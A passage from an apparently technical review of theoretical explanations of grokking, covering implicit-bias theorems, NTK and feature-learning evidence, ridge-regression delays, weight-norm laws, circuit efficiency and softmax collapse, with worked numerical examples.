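*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, by Lyu, Jin and colleagues, contains the theorem closest to Kumar and colleagues' account. The theorem applies to networks that are homogeneous in their weights, meaning that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. An L-layer ReLU network without bias terms has this property, but the theorem also requires the output to be a smooth function of the weights, which rules out ReLU.

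Training starts from the weights sθ₀, where s is a large number and θ₀ is a fixed vector at which the network outputs zero for every input. It follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, on the average training loss plus (λ/2)|θ|². The weight decay λ has to shrink as a power of 1/s as s grows. The theorem has one version for two-class problems with the exponential loss and another for regression with squared error.

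The change comes at around the time t* = (log s)/λ. For any constant c between 0 and 1, in the limit of large s:

- At time (1 − c)t*, the network computes the same solution as a kernel method using its starting NTK. In classification this is the kernel classifier with the largest margin, which means that it keeps even the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. In regression it is the smallest-norm fit.
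- At some time between t* and (1 + c)t*, the weights come close to a candidate for the smallest-norm solution of the network itself. In regression, this means the smallest weights that fit every label. In classification, it means the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and only the direction of the weights has to match.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the late solution satisfies the KKT conditions, which are first-order conditions for a minimum. A solution can satisfy these without being the global minimum, so the proof establishes only that the late solution is a candidate for it.

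The early half of the theorem holds because weight decay at first changes the size of the weights and hardly touches their direction. The weights stay close to s·exp(−λt)·θ₀. If δ is the small change in direction, homogeneity and a first-order expansion give

f(θ, x) ≈ (s·exp(−λt))ᴸ ∇f(θ₀, x) · δ.

With s = 100 and L = 2, the factor in front is 10,000 at the start, 100 halfway to t*, and 1 at t*. While the factor is large, a tiny δ fits the labels, so the features ∇f hardly change. Near t*, fitting the labels requires a δ about as large as θ₀, so the approximation fails.

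By then the training loss is very small, and so is the gradient of the sum of the loss and the weight-decay penalty. The gradients of the two terms therefore almost cancel, and the weights almost satisfy the first-order condition for a small-norm solution.

In the early phase, the weights shrink by a large factor, whereas in the usual linear regime they barely move. The NTK shrinks along with the weights but keeps its shape, so the network is still limited to the features it started with.

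### The late solution can be worse

Whether the switch improves test performance depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues show this with a "diagonal" linear network,

f(x) = Σₖ (uₖ² − vₖ²) xₖ,

in which every uₖ and vₖ starts at s. In the kernel phase, this network finds the classifier with the largest margin for a given Euclidean norm of its coefficients. If the late phase reaches the global optimum, it instead maximises the margin for a given sum of absolute coefficients, which favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

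In one experiment, a network was trained on 256 random vectors of 100,000 entries, each +1 or −1, with labels that depended on only three of the entries. Standard bounds suggest that the classifier found early in training needs on the order of 300,000 examples for this task and the one found late about 100, ignoring constants. The network fitted its training set quickly without generalising, and much later its test accuracy rose to 100%.

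They then built a dataset that suits the early solution, with 32 examples from a Gaussian cloud split by a wide gap along a random direction. A random direction has many nonzero coefficients, so the preference for few nonzero coefficients late in training harms generalisation. Test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking".

The regression version explains a delay on a multiplication table. The network is trained on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 table and must predict the rest. The kernel solution puts zero in almost every unseen entry. The late solution tends to have low rank, and a multiplication table has rank 1. Training loss fell in about 10 steps, but test loss fell only after about a million. With the experiment's settings (s = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1), t* is about 230,000 steps. This is fairly close to the observed delay,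 given that the formula is exact only in the limit of large s.

### Drifting along the zero-loss set

Lyu and colleagues' theorem describes the network shortly before and shortly after the switch, but not the path between. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe the whole path. They keep the starting weights fixed and let the weight decay λ go to zero. The network needn't be homogeneous, and its starting weights needn't be large. Training follows

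dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. First, F is smooth, which again excludes ReLU networks. Second, the weights stay bounded when the network is trained without weight decay, so that they converge to a point. This excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because there the weights grow without limit. Third, the point where the weights converge lies on a smooth surface M of local minima, and F curves upwards in every direction that leaves the surface. In regression with more weights than examples, M is usually a set of weights with zero training loss.

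Training then has two phases:

1. Over any fixed stretch of time, the path converges to the path without weight decay as λ goes to zero. This phase ends on M.
2. On the slower clock τ = λt, the path converges to the solution of dw/dτ = −P(w)w, starting from the end of the first phase. P(w) keeps only the part of a vector that runs along M.

Since −w is the direction in which the norm falls fastest, the second phase is steepest descent on the norm along the surface. It follows from rewriting the training equation on the slow clock:

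dw/dτ = −w − (1/λ)∇F(w).

When λ is small, the second term is very large anywhere off the surface M, so it cancels the part of −w that points away from M, leaving only the part along M. If λ is small enough, training ends near a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the norm on M.

Boursier and colleagues tested this by recovering a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. Training loss was near zero by time 1, but the reconstructed matrix still had many large singular values. All but three of these began to decay at about time 100, and by about time 10,000 the reconstruction matched the true matrix.

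### Both phases in a model with two parameters

The model f(x) = abx, with the single training example x = 1 and label 1, goes through both phases. Its loss is F = ½(1 − ab)², and the zero-loss set is the curve ab = 1. With weight decay the two parameters follow

da/dt = b(1 − ab) − λa, db/dt = a(1 − ab) − λb.

The same calculation shows that a² − b², which kept its starting value without weight decay, shrinks as exp(−2λt) with weight decay of any strength λ.

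Suppose that training starts at (10, 0), one of the starting points in the earlier table. In the first phase a² − b² hardly changes, and the model reaches the curve at about (10, 0.1). With λ = 0.001, the training error falls to about 1% of its starting value by time 0.05. In the second phase the parameters slide along the curve towards (1, 1), the nearest point to the origin:

| λt | a | b | a² + b² |
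|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drift | 10.00 | 0.10 | 100.02 |
| 1 | 3.69 | 0.27 | 13.68 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.66 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 2.02 |

With λ = 0.001, the last row is at time 3,000, about 60,000 times as long as the fit took. The kernel is proportional to a² + b², so it stays almost constant during the fit and then falls to a fiftieth of its size.

The same run illustrates the switch time of Lyu and colleagues. The start is 10 times (1, 0), so s = 10 and t* = 2.3/λ. At t*, a² − b² is exactly 1. For a general s, a² − b² is s^0.2 at time 0.9t* and s^−0.2 at time 1.1t*. With s = 10 these values are 1.6 and 0.63, so the switch is not sharp. They reach 100 and 0.01 only when s = 10¹⁰. In this model the change always takes a few multiples of 1/λ and only the wait before it grows with s, so the switch is sharp only relative to the wait.

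But this model doesn't grok. Its output on every input is abx, and ab stays within about λ of 1 throughout the drift, so the test loss doesn't change either.

Conversely, a linear model with two weights can generalise late although its kernel never changes. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with one training example (1, 0) labelled 1, and let the true function be x₁. If the weights start at (0, 5), fitting the example moves them to (1, 5), where the model is wrong on every input with a nonzero x₂. Then w₂ decays as 5·exp(−λt), and the test loss falls late. A slow fall in norm can therefore produce either a change in the kernel or better generalisation without the other. Boursier and colleagues describe their own result as purely about optimisation.

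### Which features appear

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) identifies the features that the network learns late, which neither theorem above does, for modular addition and similar tasks. Its framework, Li₂, covers a network with one hidden layer, squared error and weight decay λ. It divides training into lazy, independent and interactive stages.

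In the lazy stage, the output weights fit the labels using the random features of the hidden layer, which stays almost fixed. If the hidden layer never moved, the output weights would converge to the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. A single feature with value h and label y shows what happens to the gradient that reaches the hidden layer. Ridge regression gives the output weight v = hy/(h² + λ) and leaves the error λy/(h² + λ). The gradient on h is the error times v, or

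λhy²/(h² + λ)².

For small λ, this gradient is proportional to λ. With no weight decay, the fit is perfect and the hidden layer's gradient is zero. Tian proves the corresponding formula for many features, assuming a wide hidden layer with random weights, and inputs of equal length whose inner products are nearly equal. In that formula, the gradient also vanishes as the width goes to infinity, which is the NTK limit.

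The independent stage begins when this gradient starts to move the hidden weights. At first, the gradient on each hidden unit depends only on that unit, so the units learn separately. A unit with weights w and activation σ increases the quantity

E(w) = ½|Yᵀσ(Xw)|²,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and the rows of Y their labels, with the average label subtracted. E measures how strongly the unit's activations vary with the labels, and the learned features are its local maxima.

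Tian proves that for addition modulo an odd number M, with all M² pairs as training data and a squared activation, every local maximum is a wave of a single frequency over the numbers 0 to M − 1. About 2M hidden units with such features can compute the whole addition table, whereas a network that memorised each pair separately would need M². For M = 97, that is 192 units instead of 9,409.

The maxima remain when the network is trained on only a random subset of the pairs, as long as the subset has on the order of M log M pairs. For M = 97 this is about 440 pairs, or 5% of the table, up to a constant factor. In experiments, the share of the table that networks needed fell roughly as (log M)/M as M grew.

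Near this limit, solutions that generalise and solutions that memorise can both be local maxima, and the learning rate can determine which kind training reaches. With M = 127 and 20% of the table, training with the Adam optimiser led to the waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 it led to memorising features, which had a higher E.

In the interactive stage, the hidden units affect one another through the error they share. Units with similar activations push each other apart. Once the network has learned some of the frequencies, E changes so that only the frequencies it has not yet learned are still local maxima.

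Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 40% of the addition table modulo 71. They grokked with λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0. In the networks that grokked, the large changes in the output weights came before those in the hidden weights.

Even without weight decay, a useful gradient can reach the hidden layer before the fit is complete if the output weights start small. Tian suggests that this is why Kumar and colleagues saw grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, since a slow fit gives the hidden layer more time to learn.

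Kumar and colleagues found in experiments that a larger output scale slows grokking, though Tian cites them as reporting the opposite. Tian's formula for the early gradient is consistent with their finding once it accounts for their learning rate, which they divided by the square of the scale. The gradient grows in proportion to the scale without that correction, but shrinks as the scale grows with it.

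The framework doesn't give the time between stages, so it can't predict the length of the delay.

### Late features without weight decay

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that grokking can occur without weight decay. The data form four clusters in p dimensions. Inputs of the positive class are centred on μ₁ or −μ₁ and those of the negative class on μ₂ or −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equal in length. Each input has standard normal noise in every coordinate, and a small share of the training labels is wrong.

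The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights, half of them positive on average. Training uses gradient descent on the logistic loss. The theorem needs many dimensions compared with the number of examples n, so that the training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another. The cluster centres have to be far enough from the origin, the steps small, and the starting weights much smaller still. With high probability:

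- After one step, the network classifies every training example as labelled, including the wrong labels, but its test accuracy is close to 50%.
- From about Cn^0.01 steps up to √n steps, where C is a constant, it still fits every training label and its test error is close to zero.

The starting weights are so small that the first step overwrites them. Each hidden unit then holds a sum of the training inputs that activated it, with signs given by the labels. Adding up the units with positive and negative output weights cancels the kinks of the ReLU functions, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The result is approximately a linear classifier that takes the sign of

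Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ · x.

The classifier classifies each training example correctly because that example's own term is much larger than all the others together. It fails on new data because a linear function that is positive at μ₁ is negative at −μ₁, and both belong to the same class.

Over the following steps, units with positive output weights align with μ₁ or −μ₁, and units with negative output weights align with μ₂ or −μ₂. Among the positive-weight units that start out slightly aligned with μ₁, the average overlap with μ₁ grows in proportion to the number of steps. For negative-weight units, the overlap with μ₁ grows at only about √((log n)/n) times that rate, which is 0.03 times for n = 10,000 examples. Near each cluster, the units aligned with it come to dominate the output.

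The early classifier here is linear in the input, but the network isn't in the linear regime, because the first step replaces its weights. So the theorem proves that a network can learn useful features after it has fit the training data perfectly, but it doesn't show a network leaving the linear regime late.

The proven delay is also short. For a million examples, n^0.01 is about 1.15, so the delay depends almost entirely on the constant C. Xu and colleagues give no guarantee beyond √n steps, because their proof requires all training examples to contribute nearly equally to the weight updates. Later in training, the wrongly labelled examples might contribute more.

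### A phase transition at equilibrium

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, study a different kind of change. They train with weight decay and add random noise at every step, a method called Langevin dynamics. After long enough, the probability distribution of the weights stops changing. The theory describes only this equilibrium distribution and how it depends on the number of examples n, the width N and the noise level σ².

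In their main model, the inputs are Gaussian vectors of d coordinates and the target is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with z = w* · x,

where w* is a fixed direction. The network has one hidden layer with an S-shaped activation. For each hidden unit with weights w, the theory follows the overlap Φ = w · w*. When d is large, almost every unit sits at the lowest point of a function S(Φ), and the shape of S depends on

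u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN),

where σₐ² sets the typical size of the output weights. More data, less noise or a narrower network makes u larger.

For small u the only minimum is at Φ = 0. When u reaches about 30.2 (for ε = −0.3), minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become as deep as the one at zero. Some units then move to the new minima while the rest stay near zero, as droplets form in a vapour. Physicists call this a first-order transition because the new minima appear away from the old one.

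An experiment is consistent with this value. With n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σₐ² = 8/700, the formula gives u = 30.2 at a noise level of σ² = 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks and found that the cubic part of the target began to appear at about that noise level. A kernel method based on an infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

The transition separates networks that have finished training under different conditions. A slightly larger dataset or a slightly narrower network can lead to a very different final state, but this doesn't imply that any single network changes after a delay during training. The calculation also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which makes training and test error the same. Rubin and colleagues say that this approximation "washes out the generalization phenomena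 associated with Grokking". In their second model, which learns modular addition, the training set is the entire addition table.

Their evidence about training time is numerical. They trained 50 networks at each of three widths on 600 examples for 7 million epochs. At a width of 700, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. A barrier between the old minimum and the new ones could cause such a delay, but the theory doesn't give the time needed to cross it.

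Later papers sometimes miss this distinction. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the minima in this theory as exchanging stability "as regularization strength or training time increases", but training time isn't one of the theory's controls. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) do derive a distribution of grokking times in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, but their models have only one trainable layer and so allow little feature learning.

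### What drives the late phase

| Result | Source of the change | When it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Weight decay, which shrinks the weights until their direction has to change | Around (log s)/λ |
| Boursier and colleagues | Weight decay, acting along the zero-loss set | On the order of 1/λ |
| Tian | The error that remains during the fit or, with weight decay, after it | Not given |
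| Xu and colleagues | The gradient of the logistic loss | By about Cn^0.01 steps |
| Rubin and colleagues | Dataset size, width and noise, which determine the equilibrium | No prediction about time |

In the networks that Lyu and colleagues study, a classification loss can also cause a late change, because exponential and logistic losses never quite reach zero. Without weight decay, training still moves towards a large margin, but extremely slowly. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on modular addition without weight decay, and raised the learning rate as the loss fell to speed up the late phase. Test accuracy rose from about 0 to 100% as training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates, grew from 10^100 to 10^10,000.

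Noise can also cause the change. Lyu and colleagues present a theorem for the diagonal linear network in which training adds fresh random noise to the label at every step. With a small learning rate η, the network first settles on a solution that fits the data but generalises badly. After on the order of 1/η² steps, or about a million for η = 0.001, the noise has moved it to a solution that generalises. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, by contrast, more noise keeps the hidden units from learning the target direction.

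The sharpest apparent disagreement is about regression, but the two results are compatible because they define the early phase differently. Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay, yet Kumar and colleagues' polynomial network grokked with plain gradient descent. Boursier and colleagues' first, "fast" phase lasts until the flow without weight decay has converged, however long that takes. The polynomial network learns its features before then, while a small training error remains, so its whole delay falls within that phase.

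None of these theorems covers a transformer trained with AdamW and cross-entropy loss.

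## Does grokking need feature learning, and does the change come at the right time?

Linear models, whose features can't change, can still generalise late, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network can change well before test accuracy rises. These findings contradict the simplest version of the claim that networks generalise late because they learn features late. In that version, features would change at about the time that test performance improves, and a model with fixed features would not grok. Kumar and colleagues had already called the move to feature learning sufficient for grokking but not necessary. Whether it explains the delay on tasks such as modular addition remains in doubt.

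### Kernels that change early

In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) tracked how far the NTK moved from its initial state during grokking on image classification tasks. The NTK moved significantly before test performance began to rise, so these networks had left the linear regime while they still generalised badly.

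Zheng and colleagues then measured manifold capacity, which describes how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes using the network's hidden representations. The representations of all inputs with the same label form a cloud of points, called the class's manifold. Capacity depends on whether a flat boundary can still separate the clouds after they are projected onto a random subspace of n dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest n for which this works at least half the time, and manifold capacity is 2 divided by that number. Capacity is high for two compact clouds that lie far apart, because they stay separate in most projections. If the clouds are long and have only a thin gap between them, most projections make them overlap, so capacity is low even though a linear classifier could separate them in the full space.

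Capacity rose rapidly at the same time as test performance, but it didn't jump when generalisation wasn't delayed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that representational geometry may explain grokking better than the linear and feature-learning regimes do.

But the agreement in timing may be only weak evidence about the cause. *Two Speeds of Learning* cites a theorem that test accuracy in a two-layer network is an increasing function of capacity. A measure so closely tied to accuracy should rise with it, whatever the cause. A kernel can also change without becoming more useful, as in the model f(x) = abx, where the kernel shrank to a fiftieth of its size and the test loss stayed the same.

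*Two Speeds of Learning* measured the critical dimension on modular addition, on composing permutations, and on sparse parity, where the label is the product of three unknown entries out of 40, each +1 or −1. The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had already completed roughly 20–80% of its fall on training inputs and 5–50% of its fall on test inputs, depending on the task and network. So the networks were learning features during the plateau, but slowly. Where the figure for test inputs was only 5%, nearly all of the fall came once test accuracy was rising, which is close to what the regime account predicts.

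An early change can be harmful on images. Training with the MNIST recipe at first made the network's features less useful, while the critical dimension rose. The final test accuracy was only about 80%. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both the delay and the early damage disappeared. If the networks of Zheng and colleagues went through a similar phase, their early kernel change was feature learning that made the features less useful.

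### Useful features after the fit

Pracher and colleagues looked for useful kernel change after training accuracy had levelled off. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on half of the addition table modulo 97. From its NTK they computed a 97 × 97 table of average kernel values between examples with different answers, which they rescaled to remove the effect of growth in the kernel's overall size. A periodic pattern strengthened between 3,000 and 20,000 updates, although training accuracy had saturated for much of that time. The leading eigenvectors became waves over the 97 answers.

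These waves are the features the task needs. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) also found that the leading eigenvectors of the kernel in a network trained on modular addition match its Fourier features.

Pracher and colleagues, like Tian, attribute the late change to the training error that weight decay leaves. With a fixed kernel, squared error and one hidden layer, the share of a label component that remains unfitted is 2λ/(Λ + 2λ), where Λ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that component and λ is the weight decay in matching units. For λ = 0.01, this share is 2% when Λ = 1 and 67% when Λ = 0.01. The unfitted share is therefore largest where the starting features are weakest. In their simplified equations, the remaining error strengthens the kernel in the same directions, as long as fitting a component also increases its eigenvalue, which they assume and don't derive.

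Their theory also gives a reason why accuracy can jump while features grow smoothly. A test answer becomes correct only when the output for the right symbol exceeds the largest output for any wrong symbol. If many test examples reach this point at similar feature strengths, accuracy rises sharply.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, show how hard it is to recognise useful features in advance. They measured how close each hidden unit's weights were to a single wave. In networks that grokked, this measure usually rose before test accuracy reached 95%. But it also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked and in all five fully connected networks trained on random labels.

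A more specific measure, following Nanda and colleagues, is the loss computed from only the frequencies that the transformer ends up using. This loss fell closer to the time when accuracy rose. When it was halfway down, test accuracy had already begun to climb, and it reached 95% about 2,000 steps later.

The timing evidence rules out a strict version of the regime account, in which the kernel keeps its starting form until test accuracy rises. It leaves open a weaker version, in which the network starts to change early but takes a long time to learn features good enough to generalise. The weaker version is harder to test because it requires a measure of feature quality that doesn't simply repeat the test accuracy.

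### Late generalisation in ridge regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that a model with fixed features can grok. Their model is θ · φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features and θ the trainable weights. The correct answers come from some model of the same form. Training uses gradient descent on the squared error with weight decay λ, starting from random weights. For a large enough sample and enough features, and with mild conditions on the features, training goes through three stages with high probability:

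1. The training error falls below a small number ε early, at about step t₁.
2. The test error stays above a constant c long after that, until step t₂.
3. The test error eventually falls below ε as well.

The gap t₂ − t₁ can be arbitrarily long if λ is small enough. As λ goes to zero, t₂ grows as 1/λ. Unlike the theorems about the two regimes, this theorem proves the early fit, the long period of poor test performance and the final generalisation together.

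The delay is easiest to see when the correct answer is always 0. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the n training examples. Along an eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ/n with eigenvalue μ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight by

1 − η(μ + λ).

In directions where the training examples don't vary, μ is zero and only weight decay shrinks the weights, as in the earlier linear model with two weights.

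Suppose there are 1,000 features, each an independent standard normal variable, and 100 training examples. The weights start at random with a squared length of 1, and η = λ = 0.01. The test error is then the squared length of θ. The training examples span 100 directions, with eigenvalues between about 4.7 and 17. The weights shrink by at least 4.7% per step in those directions and by 0.01% per step in the other 900.

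| Step | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | below 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | close to 0 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | close to 0 | 0.12 |
| 22,500 | close to 0 | 0.01 |

Reducing λ to 0.001 moves the last row to about step 225,000. Making the starting weights ten times larger, with λ back at 0.01, moves it to about step 45,500. The kernel φ(x) · φ(x′) is constant throughout, so late generalisation does not require feature learning.

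But after the first 50 steps, this model learns nothing new and only loses the effects of its random starting weights. If the correct answers depended on the 900 unseen directions, the model would still lack that part of the solution after weight decay, which is why the theorem requires a large enough sample.

The mechanism also can't explain the polynomial network of Kumar and colleagues, which had no weight decay and no starting output to remove. In *Why do you grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that on modular addition, a network in the early, kernel-like stage of training can need far more of the addition table to generalise than one that learns features. Ridge regression can produce the delay, but on tasks like these a model with unsuitable fixed features may never generalise.

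### When linear models fail to grok

Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, tried ridge regression on a − b modulo 97, with 3,763 training pairs and features that could represent the answer exactly. The features were the cosines and sines of 2π(ra + sb)/97 for all whole numbers r and s from −M to M. The answer needs only the cosine and sine with r = 1 and s = −1. The other features are useless, and increasing M adds more of them.

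With λ = 0.01, test accuracy was 91% for 2,401 independent features, 51% for 3,249 and about 19% for 4,225, and it never rose late in training. When Kam and colleagues switched off all but 1,089 of the 4,225 features, accuracy returned to 100%.

More training would not have helped, because the solution that minimises the training error plus the weight-decay penalty was itself wrong. In a direction with eigenvalue μ, it leaves a fraction (λ/(μ + λ))² of the squared error, which is 83% for λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.001. With a large set of waves and a limited sample, more of the target lies in directions with small eigenvalues.

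Kam and colleagues present this as a limit on Xu, Vardi and Safran's theorem, but they tested only one value of λ, and the theorem concerns small values. They expect the delay to return as λ goes to zero, and preliminary runs without weight decay are consistent with this.

A linear classifier can also generalise late without weight decay. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) study the classifier w · x + b, trained by plain gradient descent on the exponential loss. A flat boundary through the origin can separate the two classes with a gap. Early in training, all the examples influence the bias b, which stays near zero if the classes are the same size. Later, the examples closest to the boundary dominate. If one class has more of these than the other, they pull b away from zero and move the boundary off centre.

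The boundary's distance from the origin is |b| divided by the length of w, so the boundary recovers as w keeps growing while b stays bounded. But the length of w grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Once b has settled, halving the distance takes roughly the square of the number of steps, for example 10,000 instead of 100. The delay here comes from which training examples lie near the boundary, and the features again stay fixed.

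The bilinear model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* is a less clear counterexample. Its output is uvx₁ + w · z, where x₁ = εy is a weak copy of the label y (+1 or −1) and the coordinates of z are noise. When there are fewer noise coordinates than training examples, the weights w quickly fit much of the training data. The coefficient on the label, θ = εuv, takes time of order 1/ε to grow, so the model can generalise late even without weight decay, and too much weight decay stops it from generalising at all.

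The paper does not identify these two phases with the linear and feature-learning regimes. But the model's kernel is (u² + v²)x₁x₁′ + z · z′, and if u and v start equal, its first term grows in proportion to θ. If θ rises from 0.01 to 1, the kernel's strength on the useful feature rises a hundredfold. This is feature learning by the NTK definition, even though the useful feature was in the input from the start.

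### Feature learning without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking on modular arithmetic in a method that has features but no neural network and no gradient descent on weights. Their Recursive Feature Machine repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training data by kernel regression. The kernel measures the distance between two inputs using a matrix M, which is the identity in the first round.
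2. At each training example, compute the gradient of the fitted function with respect to the input. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices. The result is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.
3. Use this matrix, or a power of it, as the new M.

If the fitted function depends strongly on one input coordinate and hardly at all on another, the next kernel gives much more weight to the first coordinate. The matrix M therefore holds the learned features.

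Each round fits the training data exactly, so the training loss is always zero. Test accuracy stays near zero for the first few rounds and then quickly rises to 100%. The test loss is also flat at first. Meanwhile, M gradually approaches a block-circulant form, in which each row of a block is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Waves of a single frequency are eigenvectors of such blocks, so the method arrives at the same kind of features as networks that learn modular addition. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices, an ordinary kernel method generalised without learning any features itself.

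This result supports the link between feature learning and late generalisation more directly than the network experiments do, because M is the only thing that changes between rounds. The method has no shrinking weights, weight decay or softmax. Within an early round, the fixed features fit every training example but still give wrong answers on the rest of the table.

It supports the weaker version of the regime account, because M starts to change after the first round and there is no long period with a constant kernel. The delay is measured in rounds, so we can't infer from it how many gradient steps a network needs.

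### Shrinking weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues attributed the delay to the size of the weights. When they plotted loss against the weight norm, the training curve was L-shaped, high for small norms and low for all large ones, while the test curve was U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data at a large norm and then generalises when weight decay has reduced the norm to the middle range.

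The two accounts differ on networks whose weights grow. Kumar and colleagues' runs with a rising weight norm fit only the regime account. Mehendale and Chopra give a more recent example, a fully connected network trained with squared error on addition modulo 97. Calculated from the starting distribution, the initial norm of its first layer should be about 158. Test accuracy passed 95% at around step 12,600, and by step 20,000 the norm was about 726. The network also generalised at nearly the same time without weight decay (step 12,700) as with a weight decay of 0.1 (step 13,400).

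Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the weight-norm explanation into a formula. Up to a constant factor, the delay between memorising and generalising is

(1/γ) log(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²),

where θ_mem and θ_post are the weights after memorising and after generalising. For stochastic gradient descent γ is the learning rate times the weight decay, and for AdamW it is at least that large. Under the assumptions of the theory, no delay can occur unless the weights shrink. In 293 runs the delay varied inversely with the weight decay and the learning rate, as the formula predicts.

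These runs are not evidence against feature learning, because models with and without it can share this dependence. Pracher and colleagues derived the dependence from feature learning and confirmed it in a grid of 84 × 90 settings on addition modulo 23. The proof of the delay law also assumes that the network is approximately linear in its weights near the solutions, which excludes most feature learning.

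A sharper test holds the learning rate and weight decay fixed. Mehendale and Chopra did this with 29 transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and the delays ranged from about 6,000 to 21,000 steps. If the constant factor in the formula is the same for every seed, the logarithm would have to vary by a factor of more than three to explain this range. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, the norm ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5, so the logarithm varied only from about 2.0 to 3.4, a factor of about 1.7.

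*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a related paper by the same group, also suggests that the weight norm isn't enough to explain when grokking happens. The researchers measured how evenly the variation in a network's last hidden layer spreads over different directions. This "spectral entropy" is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if all the variation lies along one direction. They mixed representations during training to prevent the entropy from falling, and rescaled the weights so that their norm followed its usual path. Grokking came about 8,300 steps later than normal. A formula based on the norm alone can't explain this delay, though mixing representations could also slow learning in ways unrelated to entropy.

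### Competing circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit, which develops quickly, and a generalising circuit, which develops slowly but produces equally large outputs with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favours the generalising circuit, and the network gradually shifts to it.

The memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra example it stores, while the generalising circuit needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising needs smaller weights than generalising. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had grokked would lose its test accuracy if training continued on a dataset smaller than this. They observed this reversal and called it "ungrokking". With a dataset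 close to the critical size, they found "semi-grokking", in which test accuracy rises late but only part of the way.

The regime account, as Kumar and colleagues state it, doesn't predict ungrokking. Once a network has learned suitable features, they should help it fit a small dataset too, and the account gives no reason why the network would lose them. However, efficiency has no obvious role in runs without weight decay, which can also grok.

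Feature learning and circuit efficiency are compatible explanations in the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, where a generalising circuit forms and the network then removes the memorising one. In the 29 transformers that Mehendale and Chopra studied, the memorising circuit was half removed about 1,000 steps after the generalising circuit was half formed, and about 1,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%. The slow formation of the generalising circuit is feature learning, while circuit efficiency explains why the network removes the memorising circuit even though it already fits the training data.

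### Rounding errors in the softmax

Some networks never generalise without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to rounding errors. The softmax function turns a classification network's outputs into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Once the network fits its training data, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its outputs, which doesn't change its answers.

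In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. With two possible answers, the probability of the right one rounds to 1 once its output exceeds the other's by more than about 16.6, and the computed loss is zero. Prieto and colleagues call this "softmax collapse". Training can then stop before the network has learned to generalise. When they replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay. They also removed the part of each update that only scales the outputs, and the networks generalised sooner.

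This explanation predicts that changing the arithmetic can decide whether a network groks, which the regime account does not predict. It can't explain the delay in networks trained with squared error, such as Kumar and colleagues' polynomial network, because they don't use a softmax. For networks trained with cross-entropy, it explains why feature learning may stop too early, but not why the features take so long to develop. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, by Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh, also attributes the delay to something growing under cross-entropy, in this case the size of the hidden representations.

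### Falling rank

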